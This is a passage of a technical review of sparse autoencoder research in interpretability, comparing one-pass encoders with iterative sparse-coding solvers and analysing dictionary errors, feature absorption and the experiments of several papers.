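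More training data helped DL-FISTA much more than the SAEs. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's MCC was about 0.5 after 100 samples and 0.98 after 1,000. Between 100 and 100,000 samples, the ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly, staying around 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. With at least 1,000 samples, DL-FISTA's codes gave an accuracy of 0.88 on the new combinations, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. All the SAEs did worse than the probe.

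JumpReLU got worse as the data increased, which suggests a problem in its training. A limit on what one pass can compute would stop an encoder from improving, but it would not make the encoder worse.

### Why the largest problems say little about encoders

The number of training samples stayed at 5,000 as the number of features grew. With 10 active features per sample, each feature appears about 500 times when there are 100 features, 10 times when there are 5,000, and 5 times when there are 10,000. In the experiment on training data, DL-FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.5 with 10 appearances per feature and 0.98 with 100. Its decline as the number of features grows may therefore be mostly due to a shortage of examples.

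The sparse coding objective also stops favouring the true dictionary when there are as many atoms as training samples. If atoms have length 1, a code's total strength can't be less than the length of the reconstruction, and a single atom that points in the same direction as the activation reaches this minimum. With 5,000 atoms and 5,000 training activations, a dictionary that stores one activation per atom therefore gets a lower objective value than the true dictionary, so even perfect optimisation would learn the wrong features.

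At 5,000 features, the atoms learned by both the SAEs and DL-FISTA had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. The main text describes the ratio of dimensions to features as fixed in this experiment, but in the figure captions the number of dimensions follows the compressed-sensing bound, which gives about 125 dimensions for 5,000 features. Two sets of 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions, matched one to one, would have an average similarity of about 0.3. If the captions are right, the learned dictionaries were no better than random ones, and no encoder could have produced good codes from them.

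*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that DL-FISTA does about equally well on familiar and new combinations even when its dictionary is bad, and takes this as a sign that the method has no compositional problem. But an MCC of 0.3 is already so low that it has little room to fall on new combinations.

### FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary

The team kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA to find out which part of the SAE fails. The encoder and FISTA both had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where dictionary learning worked. Replacing the encoder didn't consistently improve accuracy on feature 1 either. The team concludes that the dictionary limits the SAE and that better inference can't make up for it.

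The dictionaries' errors were in the directions of their atoms. The learned atoms had almost exactly the right length, and giving them the true lengths changed nothing. The average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the types of SAE. TopK with 100 features had the highest average, and 90% of its atoms were close to true ones. DL-FISTA also exceeded 0.9 at this size.

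Support precision is the share of the features an encoder marks as active that really are active. In the smaller problems, ReLU and JumpReLU activated about 90% of all features and had a precision of about 0.1. If 10 of 100 features are active, choosing at random also gives a precision of 0.1, so these encoders were hardly selecting anything. At 5,000 features, ReLU activated about 120 with a precision of 0.009, and JumpReLU about 300 with a precision of 0.005. TopK activated the correct number of features, but its precision fell from 0.49 at 100 features to 0.03 at 5,000.

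An encoder might also choose the right features but get their strengths wrong. To check this, the team refitted the strengths of the selected features by least squares. At 5,000 features, refitting made the codes worse, as one would expect if most of the selected features were wrong.

TopK at 100 features is an exception to the paper's conclusion. Running FISTA on TopK's dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations, comparable with DL-FISTA. According to the paper's guide to its metrics, the encoder is at fault when the atoms are close to the true ones but the codes are poor. TopK's cosine similarity of 0.93 and support precision of 0.49 fit that description.

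A rough calculation shows how much of this error one pass can explain. It assumes that a TopK encoder uses the true dictionary as its weights and that the interference between random atoms is Gaussian noise. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, about 56% of the features the encoder selects are correct. With 5,000 features in 125 dimensions, about 50% are correct. The SAE's precision of 0.49 at 100 features is close to the estimate for the true dictionary, but its precision of 0.03 at 5,000 features is far below it. The main limit on selecting features was therefore probably the encoder in the small problem and the dictionary in the large one. Trained encoder weights might do better than the dictionary's own, so these percentages are not upper limits for one pass.

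The gain from replacing TopK's encoder is harder to measure because the MCCs before and after the replacement come from different experiments. TopK's codes had an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, while the 0.87 after the replacement was measured on the shifted test set. Comparing these figures would give a gain of more than 0.4, but the TopK SAEs in the two experiments may have differed in quality. By the same rough calculation, one pass with the true dictionary would give an MCC of about 0.7, and codes with a precision of 0.49 should not be far below that.

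Two figure captions in the appendix also contradict the text, giving TopK a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size and a precision of about 0.5. If the captions were right, the encoder would be the main problem at 5,000 features too. The text is more plausible, because the paper's training curves show that no method gets close to the true atoms at that size, and 10 examples per feature are unlikely to be enough to learn them.

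### Encoder or dictionary?

Different versions of the abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* differ on the paper's main result, the cause of SAEs' failure on new combinations of features. The version in the UAI conference proceedings of August 2026 attributes the failure to the encoder. It states that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference substantially improves results on new combinations, even when it uses an SAE's dictionary. The version in the ICML 2026 listing calls the failure a dictionary learning challenge, "not an amortisation problem", and the revised version of October 2026 also attributes it to the dictionary. The accompanying code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), attributes it to atoms that point in wrong directions.

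Parts of the October version still support the earlier conclusion. Its section on the number of dimensions concludes that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck", and its appendix reports that FISTA on the SAE's dictionary consistently improves on the SAE's own codes, most clearly on new combinations. These passages may be left over from the earlier text, but they also describe real results.

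The statement about the number of dimensions goes beyond the evidence. The experiment compared complete SAEs with FISTA on the true dictionary and with DL-FISTA, so both the encoder and the dictionary differed, and either could explain a gap in the results.

The claim of consistent improvement fits the main text if the improvements are usually small. With 5,000 features and the best choice of the penalty weight λ, FISTA raised the MCC on ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries from about 0.25 to about 0.4, while the oracle reached about 0.95. Better inference closed about a fifth of the gap to the oracle. The dictionary must account for much of the rest, since FISTA solves the problem almost perfectly with the true dictionary.

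This supports a limited version of the October conclusion, that at large sizes the SAE's dictionary was bad enough to cause failure whichever inference method was used. It does not show that the encoder was good enough, because even a good encoder gives bad codes with a bad dictionary, so swapping encoders can't show how much the encoder would matter with a good one. At 100 features with TopK, the dictionary was good, and FISTA produced good codes from it. Similarly, on Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, orthogonal matching pursuit extracted much more consistent codes than the encoder from nearly the same dictionaries.

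The encoder may also be the cause of a bad dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues cite the October conclusion and add that the two faults are coupled, because the inferred codes determine how training changes the dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports a relevant experiment that used each SAE's dictionary as the starting point for DL-FISTA. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary went from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates, whereas a random dictionary needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries also saved 20 to 50 rounds, and all of them ended up as good as dictionaries learned from a random start. Learning with FISTA's codes thus repaired a dictionary that learning with the encoder's codes had left wrong, so the SAE's failure was not due to its data or a bad starting point.

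However, besides using FISTA, DL-FISTA refits its dictionary by least squares, and it used a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 used in SAE training. The paper acknowledges this mismatch. To rule it out as an explanation, the team varied λ when running FISTA on finished dictionaries, but that can't show what a stronger penalty would have done while the SAE was learning. An encoder that activates 90% of its features seems to have been trained with too weak a penalty. With 100 atoms in 47 dimensions and almost no penalty for using them, a great many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. The ReLU SAE's bad dictionary may therefore be due to the objective rather than the encoder's architecture. TopK needs no penalty, which may be why its dictionary was so much better.

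*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives further evidence that SAE dictionaries can go wrong. In its synthetic experiments, reconstruction error fell within a few thousand training updates, but the atoms' directions kept changing slowly long afterwards. Under unfavourable conditions, only a small minority of true features got a closely aligned atom of their own. Someone who stopped training when the error levelled off could easily end up with wrong directions. The paper also cites a proof that exact inference would not always help, because the sparse coding objective itself can favour the wrong dictionary. For two features, one the parent of the other, the best dictionary under that objective has one atom for the parent and another for the two combined.

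### The comparison that would isolate the encoder

To measure the encoder's own contribution, one would fix the dictionary to the true one, train an encoder on some combinations of features, and test it on combinations withheld from training. One would then compare its score with that of FISTA using the same dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives results for three of the four cells below.

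| | Trained SAE encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's dictionary | MCC 0.2–0.5 | 0.15–0.4, but 0.87 for TopK with 100 features |
| True dictionary | no result | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones |

O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders on the true dictionary but tested them only on familiar kinds of data. An experiment to fill this gap would have to test the encoder on both familiar and new combinations of features. Poor results on both would mean that the encoder was too simple or badly trained, while poor results only on new combinations would mean that it had learned which features occur together. Training a multilayer encoder as well would help to distinguish these faults, since extra capacity should improve results on familiar combinations but need not improve them on new ones.

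In its three-feature case, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* adds a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The codes became nearly perfect on feature pairs seen in training but were completely wrong on the withheld pair, because the encoder assigned every activation to one of the training pairs.

The paper concludes that reducing the amortisation error is not enough for generalisation. The result also suggests that the encoder failed to generalise, as in the worked example. If the codes for both training pairs are right and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, its three atoms must be nearly right too, because the two pairs together use all three. FISTA should then be able to decode the withheld pair, so the dictionary can't explain the failure. A lack of capacity can't explain it either, because an encoder that computes the larger of two readings for each feature would be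 correct on all three pairs.

The three-feature case is still only a partial substitute. No FISTA run is reported for that dictionary, and the results are given as plots. The shift is also much more severe than in the larger experiments. Feature 1 has only one partner in training, so the data contain no example of how to separate it from anything else. With 100 features, it has about 49 partners in training, and the other features occur in all pairs. An encoder might learn a general rule from so many examples and apply it to the new pairs, but we can't tell from the three-feature case whether it would.

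The two supervised methods in the paper do not depend on a learned dictionary, but they read features from activations with a weaker function than an SAE encoder. The classifier with 75% accuracy on the withheld pair has a single linear boundary. The linear probe, trained on the true feature strengths, has no ReLU or TopK rule to suppress false readings, and its MCC collapses even on familiar combinations. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence about linear read-outs than about compositional shift.

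Work on LISTA offers evidence about other kinds of shift. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) attributes LISTA's speed partly to fitting the distribution of its inputs, whereas ISTA and FISTA make no assumption about that distribution. It predicts that LISTA will deteriorate if the dictionary changes slightly. *Learned ISTA with Error-based Thresholding for Adaptive Sparse Coding* (2021) trained LISTA-type encoders at one level of sparsity and tested them at others. A version with thresholds that adapt to the reconstruction error did better than the ordinary encoders, and its advantage grew as the test data moved further from the training data. This suggests that fixed thresholds work poorly when the number of active features changes. These tests varied only the level of sparsity, so they don't directly show how encoders handle new combinations of features.

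A more recent experiment shows that an encoder can become very accurate while its dictionary stays imperfect. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had an AI agent search for better SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data. The agent's changes, which included a LISTA-style encoder with a few refinement steps, together raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes. The dictionary's MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin then trained a dictionary of the same size directly on the true codes, and its MCC reached only about 0.87. Even perfect inference would have left the atoms somewhat wrong, most likely because the SAE had fewer features than the data.

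An encoder can therefore still find the right features with an imperfect dictionary, though these atoms were far closer to the true ones than those in the 5,000-feature problem. Chanin warns that the agent may have tuned its changes to this one benchmark. Using more than three refinement steps improved reconstruction but made the encoder track the true features less well. The test data also had the same correlations between features as the training data, so an encoder would not have scored worse for having learned those correlations.

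## Replacing the encoder of an already trained autoencoder

Unlike synthetic data, a real language model comes with no record of which features are active, and even the number of features is unknown. On toy models, Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw SAE results change abruptly at the true number of features. Lewis Smith reports that they never saw such a clean change on a language model, in the research notes that Conmy, Nanda and their colleagues published in 2024.

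Researchers can still test the encoder separately by replacing it with a solver in a trained SAE, as with synthetic data, so that only the codes change. On synthetic data, this helped most where the dictionary was already good. On real activations, researchers have to judge the new codes indirectly, by checking how well a given number of active features reconstructs the activation, how well the language model performs when the reconstruction replaces the activation, or whether people can understand the features.

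The usual measure of how well the model works is called loss recovered. The reconstruction replaces the activation inside the running model, which then predicts the next token as usual:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L′ its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss when zeros replace the activation. Loss recovered can be high even when the reconstruction does a lot of damage, because zeros raise the loss so much. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) list an SAE for the language model Gemma-7B with a loss recovered of 92%. Its reconstructions raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.93, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about a quarter of its normal probability.

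### Gradient pursuit on trained dictionaries

Smith used several SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. They had ReLU encoders and different penalties on total strength, so they activated different numbers of features on average. Smith ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary with a range of limits on the number of active features, then measured loss recovered.

With the same number of active features, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. Smith gives the results as curves rather than numbers, and reports similar results for other parts of the network and for larger models. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly, so a strong solver can't make up for meaningless atoms.

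The best dictionary came from an SAE that activated 99 features on average. Even when gradient pursuit could use only about 20 features, it beat the others, including those trained to work with about that many. Smith reached a similar conclusion without a solver, by keeping only the encoder's k largest strengths. A strong sparsity penalty therefore seems to make the dictionary itself worse, whichever method computes the codes later.

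The evidence on interpretability is limited. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference between the two methods. For one feature, Smith plotted the strengths from gradient pursuit against those from the encoder. The two sets of strengths agreed closely where the feature was strongly present and were barely correlated where it was weak. The two methods also tended to choose different features, mostly among the weak ones. Smith left open whether weak activations are noise or real features that the two methods detect differently.

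The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the encoder, as Smith acknowledges. A ReLU encoder produces many tiny strengths that contribute little to the reconstruction but count as active features. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, because it gives each feature it selects a substantial strength. Deleting the encoder's tiny strengths would remove some of its disadvantage, because it would have fewer active features and its reconstruction would barely change.

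### Better selection, or adjustments to weak features?

A commenter on the notes suspected that gradient pursuit mostly relearns the encoder and adds some uninterpretable adjustments at low strengths. This would improve the reconstruction without making the solver any better at recognising which interpretable features are present. To test this, the commenter proposed setting all strengths below some threshold to zero for both methods and checking whether gradient pursuit's advantage disappears.

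Smith replied that the team had already compared gradient pursuit with two alternatives. One used the encoder to select the features and then optimised only their strengths. The other applied a learned rescaling to the encoder's strengths to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently outperformed both. Smith also doubted that the proposed threshold would change much, because gradient pursuit seldom assigns low strengths, and suggested that the encoder's weak activations may be just interference.

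The first comparison addresses much of the objection. If both methods had chosen the same features, the encoder's features with optimal strengths would reconstruct the activation at least as well as gradient pursuit, which refits its strengths only approximately. Gradient pursuit's remaining advantage must therefore come from choosing different features.

But these features are better only at reconstructing the activation. On SynthSAEBench's synthetic data, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best but was poor at detecting the true features. Smith was also cautious about interpretability, because the team had not done a systematic blind comparison, which would have taken a lot of people's time. Smith also mentioned that gradient pursuit almost always picks a new feature orthogonal to the ones it has already chosen. It may therefore miss a feature that is present but closely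 related to an earlier choice.

Smith considered the swap much less likely than full sparse coding to find features that the network cannot use, because the atoms still come from an SAE. A solver could still activate an atom where the network does not use it, and neither reconstruction nor loss recovered would show this for a single feature.

### A smaller gap with newer encoders

Part of the gap in Smith's experiment came from the plain ReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from calculating its strength. In its usual form, it is equivalent to a one-pass encoder with JumpReLU. In an appendix, Smith repeated the encoder swap on gated and ordinary SAEs and found a much smaller gap between the encoder and gradient pursuit for the gated ones.

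Shrinkage alone does not explain the difference. Smith also took an ordinary SAE, froze its encoder and the directions of its atoms, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for the strengths, but it still did not match the gated SAE. The thresholds probably helped by removing weak false activations, which one pass can do just as well as a solver can. Gated training also produced slightly better dictionaries at most sparsity levels, although the best ordinary dictionary, again from an SAE with about 99 active features, was comparable to the best gated one.

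Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the swap on a much larger model. They used JumpReLU SAEs of several sizes from the public Gemma Scope collection, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Gradient pursuit had to use exactly as many features for each activation as the encoder had used, about 60 on average, and it reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%.

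Engels and colleagues also divided the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, the nonlinear error. They argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn than the linear part does. As evidence, they trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left more variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%) and had less interpretable features. Gradient pursuit hardly changed the nonlinear error, and they guess that the method mainly corrected simple linear errors such as shrinkage.

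Most of the reconstruction error in these SAEs seems to come from the dictionary, or from activations that do not fit the sparse model at all. If wrong codes were the main cause, a better solver should have helped far more. Gradient pursuit is greedy, though, so an exact solver might gain somewhat more than 5%.

However, quite different codes can reconstruct an activation about equally well, so the encoder may pick the wrong features even when the gap in reconstruction is small.

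### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Reconstruction error can't detect the fault called feature absorption. *Broken Latents*, a study of toy models, uses "animal" and "dog" as an example of parent and child features. Suppose a network represents the two as perpendicular directions. A text about cats then produces the animal direction alone, and a text about dogs produces the sum of both.

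The natural dictionary has one atom for each direction, and representing a dog takes both atoms at strength 1. Another dictionary keeps the animal atom but replaces the dog atom with one that points halfway between the two directions. Representing a dog then takes only this combined atom, at strength 1.41, so the animal atom fires for cats, horses and cows but not for dogs.

With exact per-sample inference and λ = 0.1, the objective ‖y − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ| has these values:

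| Activation | Separate atoms | Combined atom |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" alone | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| "animal" and "dog" | 0.195 | 0.139 |
| "dog" alone | 0.098 | 0.568 |

If dogs are always animals, the third case never occurs and the combined atom gives a lower total. This calculation involves no encoder. Having all three atoms in the dictionary would not help, because an exact solver would still code a dog with the combined atom, and matching pursuit would pick that atom first. A penalty on the number of active features also favours the combined atom, since it replaces two active features with one.

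The dog direction might sometimes occur without the animal direction, perhaps in a text about hot dogs. The combined atom fits that case badly, but it still gives the lower total if the dog direction occurs with the animal direction more than about 8 times as often as without it. With λ = 0.3, a ratio of 2.7 is enough. This agrees with *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, which found that absorption can happen even when the features do not always occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. The effect of the penalty may also be why Smith got the best dictionary from an SAE with a weak one.

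*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a broader version in which the general feature's strength is any fixed multiple of the specific feature's. The combined atom contributes exactly what the two separate atoms did, so reconstruction error and loss recovered stay the same. Noticing that anything is missing requires outside knowledge of the concept.

Spelling provides such knowledge, since everyone can check which letter a word begins with. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes a feature in Gemma Scope that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays silent on a few particular tokens, for which more specific features have taken over. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, turns this into a score, and *AbsTopK* (2025) explains the procedure:

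1. Train a supervised linear probe to recognise a first letter.
2. Find the SAE feature, or the few features, that track the same letter best.
3. Collect the tokens on which the probe succeeds but these features fail.
4. Check whether other active features supply the missing direction. They must point at least slightly the same way as the probe and account for at least 40% of the activation's component along it.

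A one-pass encoder can carry out complete absorption with an amortisation gap of zero. In the dog example, its row for "animal" can be the animal direction minus the dog direction, which gives a score of 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Its row for the combined atom can be 1.41 times the dog direction. With biases of −λ/2, the encoder's outputs match those of an exact solver.

An encoder that has to reuse the atoms as its weights cannot do this. With the combined dictionary, it gives "animal" a score of 1 on every dog and the combined atom a score of 0.71 on every cat, so it reconstructs both badly. With separate atoms, its reconstruction is exact. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* solved absorption in its toy models by tying the weights this way. So the encoder does matter, but in these cases restricting it prevents absorption, while a free encoder and an exact solver both allow it.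 Tying the weights may not work as well on real activations, where atoms overlap and tied weights cause interference.

Another remedy is to change the objective. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on the norm of each feature's strengths across a batch, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take a batch of 90 other animals and 10 dogs. The ordinary penalty adds up all the strengths, which gives 110 for separate atoms and 104 for the combined atom, so it rewards absorption. The sum of the two batch norms is 13.2 for separate atoms and 14.0 for the combined one, so the new penalty favours separate atoms. In this example, it would favour the combined atom if more than half of the animals were dogs. On real SAEs, *C²R* found that its penalty met the condition for discouraging absorption in 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs, and that the exceptions were mild cases.

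### Does the shared encoder cause absorption?

Sun and colleagues instead attribute absorption to amortised inference. They give the same explanation for dead features, dense features (which are active on a large share of inputs) and feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of splitting in which a feature for punctuation marks breaks up into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks.

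Sun and colleagues first tracked SAEs through training and found that greater sparsity usually made several of these faults worse. This is consistent with their explanation, but the objective could explain it equally well, because a higher λ increases how much absorption lowers the loss, even with an exact solver.

In their second, more direct test, they replaced the encoder with methods that rely on it less, and the indicators of these faults improved significantly. A third-party summary of Sun and colleagues' paper describes a comparison of three methods on the same dictionary: the ordinary encoder, semi-amortised inference with a few ISTA steps, and ISTA run from zero. The numbers that follow also come from that summary.

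Sun and colleagues adjusted λ so that the methods activated similar numbers of features. This precaution matters because a code with more active features has fewer gaps for an absorption test to detect. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the semi-amortised method lowered the absorption rate from 0.225 to 0.134 and the share of dead features from 31% to 2%.

The baseline in that comparison looks broken. The summary gives the ordinary encoder a normalised squared error of 1.499. An output of all zeros would score 1, as would the average activation in another common version of the measure. If the figure is right, the encoder's reconstructions were worse than a constant output. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAE on the same language model had an error of 0.166.

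The semi-amortised error was 0.087, so the dictionary could represent the activations well. The 94% reduction is far larger than the 3–5% that Engels and colleagues got from working encoders. A simple mistake of scale could produce a baseline error this high. An encoder that chose all the right features but made them 2.2 times too strong would have an error of about 1.5. Lewis Smith's two comparisons, rescaling the encoder's strengths and refitting them on the features it had chosen, would show whether the ISTA steps corrected more than scale. Until someone runs them, the Pythia result is weak evidence about one-pass encoders in general.

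Another reason the drop in dead features is hard to interpret is that a formerly dead feature may fire without representing anything. Dead features get little training, so many of their atoms may still point in nearly random directions. A solver will activate any atom that reduces the remaining error, including one that matches that error by chance. One would have to look at the texts that activate a feature to find out whether it represents anything.

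Increasing the number of ISTA steps for a BatchTopK SAE from 5 to 50 reduced the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, but the absorption rate stayed roughly level, going from 0.110 to 0.121. If absorption came from the distance between the encoder's code and the best code, it should have fallen along with the error. The result is what one would expect if the dictionary's atoms had already absorbed the general features.

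In the dog example, refinement can repair the code when absorption is partial, but not when it is complete. With complete absorption, the encoder's code for a dog is already the best one for that dictionary, so more ISTA steps will not bring the animal feature back. Suppose instead that the dog atom contains only half of the animal direction, and the encoder still leaves the animal feature off. The reconstruction is then missing the other half, so ISTA turns the animal feature on at about half strength. This error comes from the encoder, and refinement gives a more accurate code. The first few steps might be enough for most of these repairs, which would explain an early improvement followed by no further change.

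According to the summary, on Gemma-2-2B with a JumpReLU SAE, the absorption rate fell from 0.923 to exactly 0, while the normalised error fell only from 0.341 to 0.236. Partial absorption could explain some of this, but such a complete change also raises doubts about the measure. The summary describes the absorption rate as recording whether related features activate when the main one is inactive. ISTA has no threshold like JumpReLU's, so after refinement the main feature could count as active at a strength the encoder would have discarded.

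The experiments show that refinement changes these metrics. The encoder may be responsible for some partial absorption, but the experiments do not show that sharing an encoder is the root cause. Replacing the encoder after training also cannot test whether the original encoder led the dictionary to learn absorbing atoms. Testing this would require training dictionaries with different inference methods under the same objective.

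### Separate encoders for groups of features

Sun and colleagues' own method, LocA-SAE, is meant to reduce these faults without the cost of solving for each activation. It starts from an ordinary trained SAE and measures how varied the inputs are that activate each feature. For feature j, it scales all the activations on which j fires to length 1 and takes their mean, μⱼ. The angular variance is

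1 − ‖μⱼ‖

which is 0 if all these activations point the same way and close to 1 if they are scattered. Sun and colleagues use this value as a sign of how many different meanings a feature has. A broad but perfectly coherent feature such as "animal" could also score high, since it fires in many different contexts.

According to the summary, LocA-SAE then sorts the features by angular variance into eight groups. Each group gets its own encoder, initialised from the original weights. Each also gets its own TopK limit, for example 6 active features in one group and 1 in another. All groups share the same dictionary, and further training adjusts the whole model.

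Giving each group its own encoder mainly changes how features are selected after they are scored. Features now compete only within their group, and a fixed number can be selected from each group. In an ordinary SAE encoder, every feature already has its own row of weights and its own offset, so if the group encoders are single linear layers, as the description suggests, placing their rows in one matrix gives an ordinary encoder that computes the same raw scores.

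This could reduce absorption in a way that has little to do with amortisation. Under a single TopK limit, coding a dog with one feature instead of two frees a place for any other feature. If "animal" and "dog" are in different groups, merging them frees a place that only other features in the animal group can use. The new sparsity constraint therefore changes the incentive to absorb, but inference still takes a single pass.

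The reported numbers fit this reading. On Pythia, LocA-SAE had a lower absorption rate than the semi-amortised method (0.055 compared with 0.134) but about five times the normalised error (0.427 compared with 0.087). Comparisons with an ordinary TopK SAE given the same extra training, and with an SAE that has randomly chosen groups and the same limits, would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training, how much from the separate limits, and how much from grouping by angular variance.

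## Training dictionaries with stronger encoders on real models

Replacing the encoder of a trained autoencoder leaves a dictionary partly shaped by the old encoder. Training with a stronger encoder from the start lets the dictionary adapt to better codes. Not everyone wants a stronger encoder, because the usual one-pass encoder is weak partly by design.

### The argument for a weak encoder

O'Neill and colleagues trace the argument to Bricken and colleagues (2023), who worried that a more powerful method might extract features the language model does not use. A neuron in the model's next layer processes the activation much as a one-pass encoder does, so if detecting a feature requires an iterative solver, no single neuron there can respond only to that feature.

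A similar problem arises with strengths. In the earlier example of two atoms at 60 degrees, the activation contained the first atom at strength 2, but a neuron with that atom as its weights receives 2.5. A good solver recovers roughly 2, the strength that earlier layers stored, while the one-pass reading gives the 2.5 that the neuron receives. An interpreter needs the first number to study what the activation contains and the second to study what the next layer does with it.

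O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to one pass goes too far. An activation comes from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, so they argue that an encoder of similar complexity should describe it better. This addresses how earlier layers wrote the features, while the original worry was about how later layers read them. However, several later layers can also read a feature together.

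No ReLU row can pick out the third of the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2) when one is active at a time, but two successive layers can. If the activation is (x, y), one layer can compute ReLU(x − y), and the next can subtract the result from x, which is still available because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. This gives the smaller of x and y, which is 0.71 times the strength when the third atom is active and zero when either of the others is. The argument therefore supports an encoder no stronger than the layers that follow, which may be considerably stronger than a one-pass encoder.

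### A multilayer encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues tested a related prediction that features from stronger encoders would be harder to interpret. They trained three models on activations from layer 9 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. One had a one-pass ReLU encoder, one had an encoder with a hidden layer, and one used sparse coding through the locally competitive algorithm. Each learned 16,896 features from 406 million tokens of web text, with the same learning rate and penalty weight. The researchers gave inactive features new random directions every 15,000 steps.

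| Method | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Dead features | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The multilayer encoder had a lower error than the one-pass encoder while using fewer features per activation. It also had twice as many dead features, leaving about 13,200 in use, compared with 15,000 for the one-pass encoder. Sparse coding had the highest error but used only about half as many features, so these figures don't show which method reconstructs better at equal sparsity. Sparse coding had no dead features only because it gave features tiny nonzero strengths.

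The interpretability score comes from an automated test of 500 random features per method:

1. Find the ten tokens that activate the feature most strongly in a test set of 13.1 million, and the output tokens that its direction promotes or suppresses most.
2. Have the language model GPT-4o write a short explanation of the feature from this evidence.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4o, with at least five new examples that activate the feature and five that do not, and have it predict which are which.
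4. Compute the F1 score of the predictions.

A judge that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67 if the two kinds of example were equally common. The one-pass and sparse coding features had a median of about 0.6, so by this measure the explanations for most of them were no better than a constant answer. The multilayer encoder's 0.83 is well above 0.67.

O'Neill and colleagues' result supports their conclusion that interpretability does not require a simple encoder. It doesn't answer the original worry, because a feature can be easy to explain and still play no part in the model's later computation. The researchers gave GPT-4o each feature's direct effect on the output as a clue, but they did not remove features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. After layer 9, few layers remain to extract anything complicated from the activations.

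The higher score does not seem to come from the extra dead features. Even if the multilayer encoder had simply lost its least interpretable features, the effect would be small, because removing the worst eighth of the one-pass encoder's live features would raise its median score only to what is now the 56th percentile. A high score also does not require an expressive encoder. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study of vision models in which K-means clustering, which assigns each activation to a single cluster, gave more interpretable results than SAEs.

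A more serious limitation is that the test relies on strong activations. When Lewis Smith compared an SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, the two agreed closely where a feature was strongly present and hardly at all where it was weak. A score based on the strongest activations therefore provides little evidence about weak activations, where the choice of encoder matters most. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest sampling activations of all strengths.

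Sparse coding scored no better than the one-pass encoder. It solves for each activation separately, so it should have scored best if sharing an encoder across inputs were the main fault. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training is the likely reason for its score, since they had not tuned their sparse coding method for an experiment of this size. They also say that the multilayer encoder's lead over the one-pass encoder still needs an explanation. The lead could come from better codes, a better dictionary or both.

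The comparison covers one layer of one small model. It uses one trained model per method and a plain ReLU rather than a newer activation rule. The reported Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 1,856 is also inconsistent with the sample size, because the statistic can't exceed the number of scores, and 500 features from each of three methods give only 1,500. The difference in medians is probably too large to be explained by chance variation between features, but another training run might give a different result.

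### Training with matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues wanted a stronger encoder for a different reason. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they start from evidence that language models give a general feature and its more specific children perpendicular directions, while the children of one parent may overlap. They call this conditional orthogonality. Their matching pursuit SAE should suit it, because after choosing each feature it subtracts that feature's contribution and looks for the next one in what remains.

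The first test used 20 synthetic features, made up of 11 parents and nine children. Three of the parents had three children each. When siblings overlapped only a little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, and their atoms for children pointed partly towards the parent. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. Only the matching pursuit SAE reproduced both the separation between levels and the overlaps within them.

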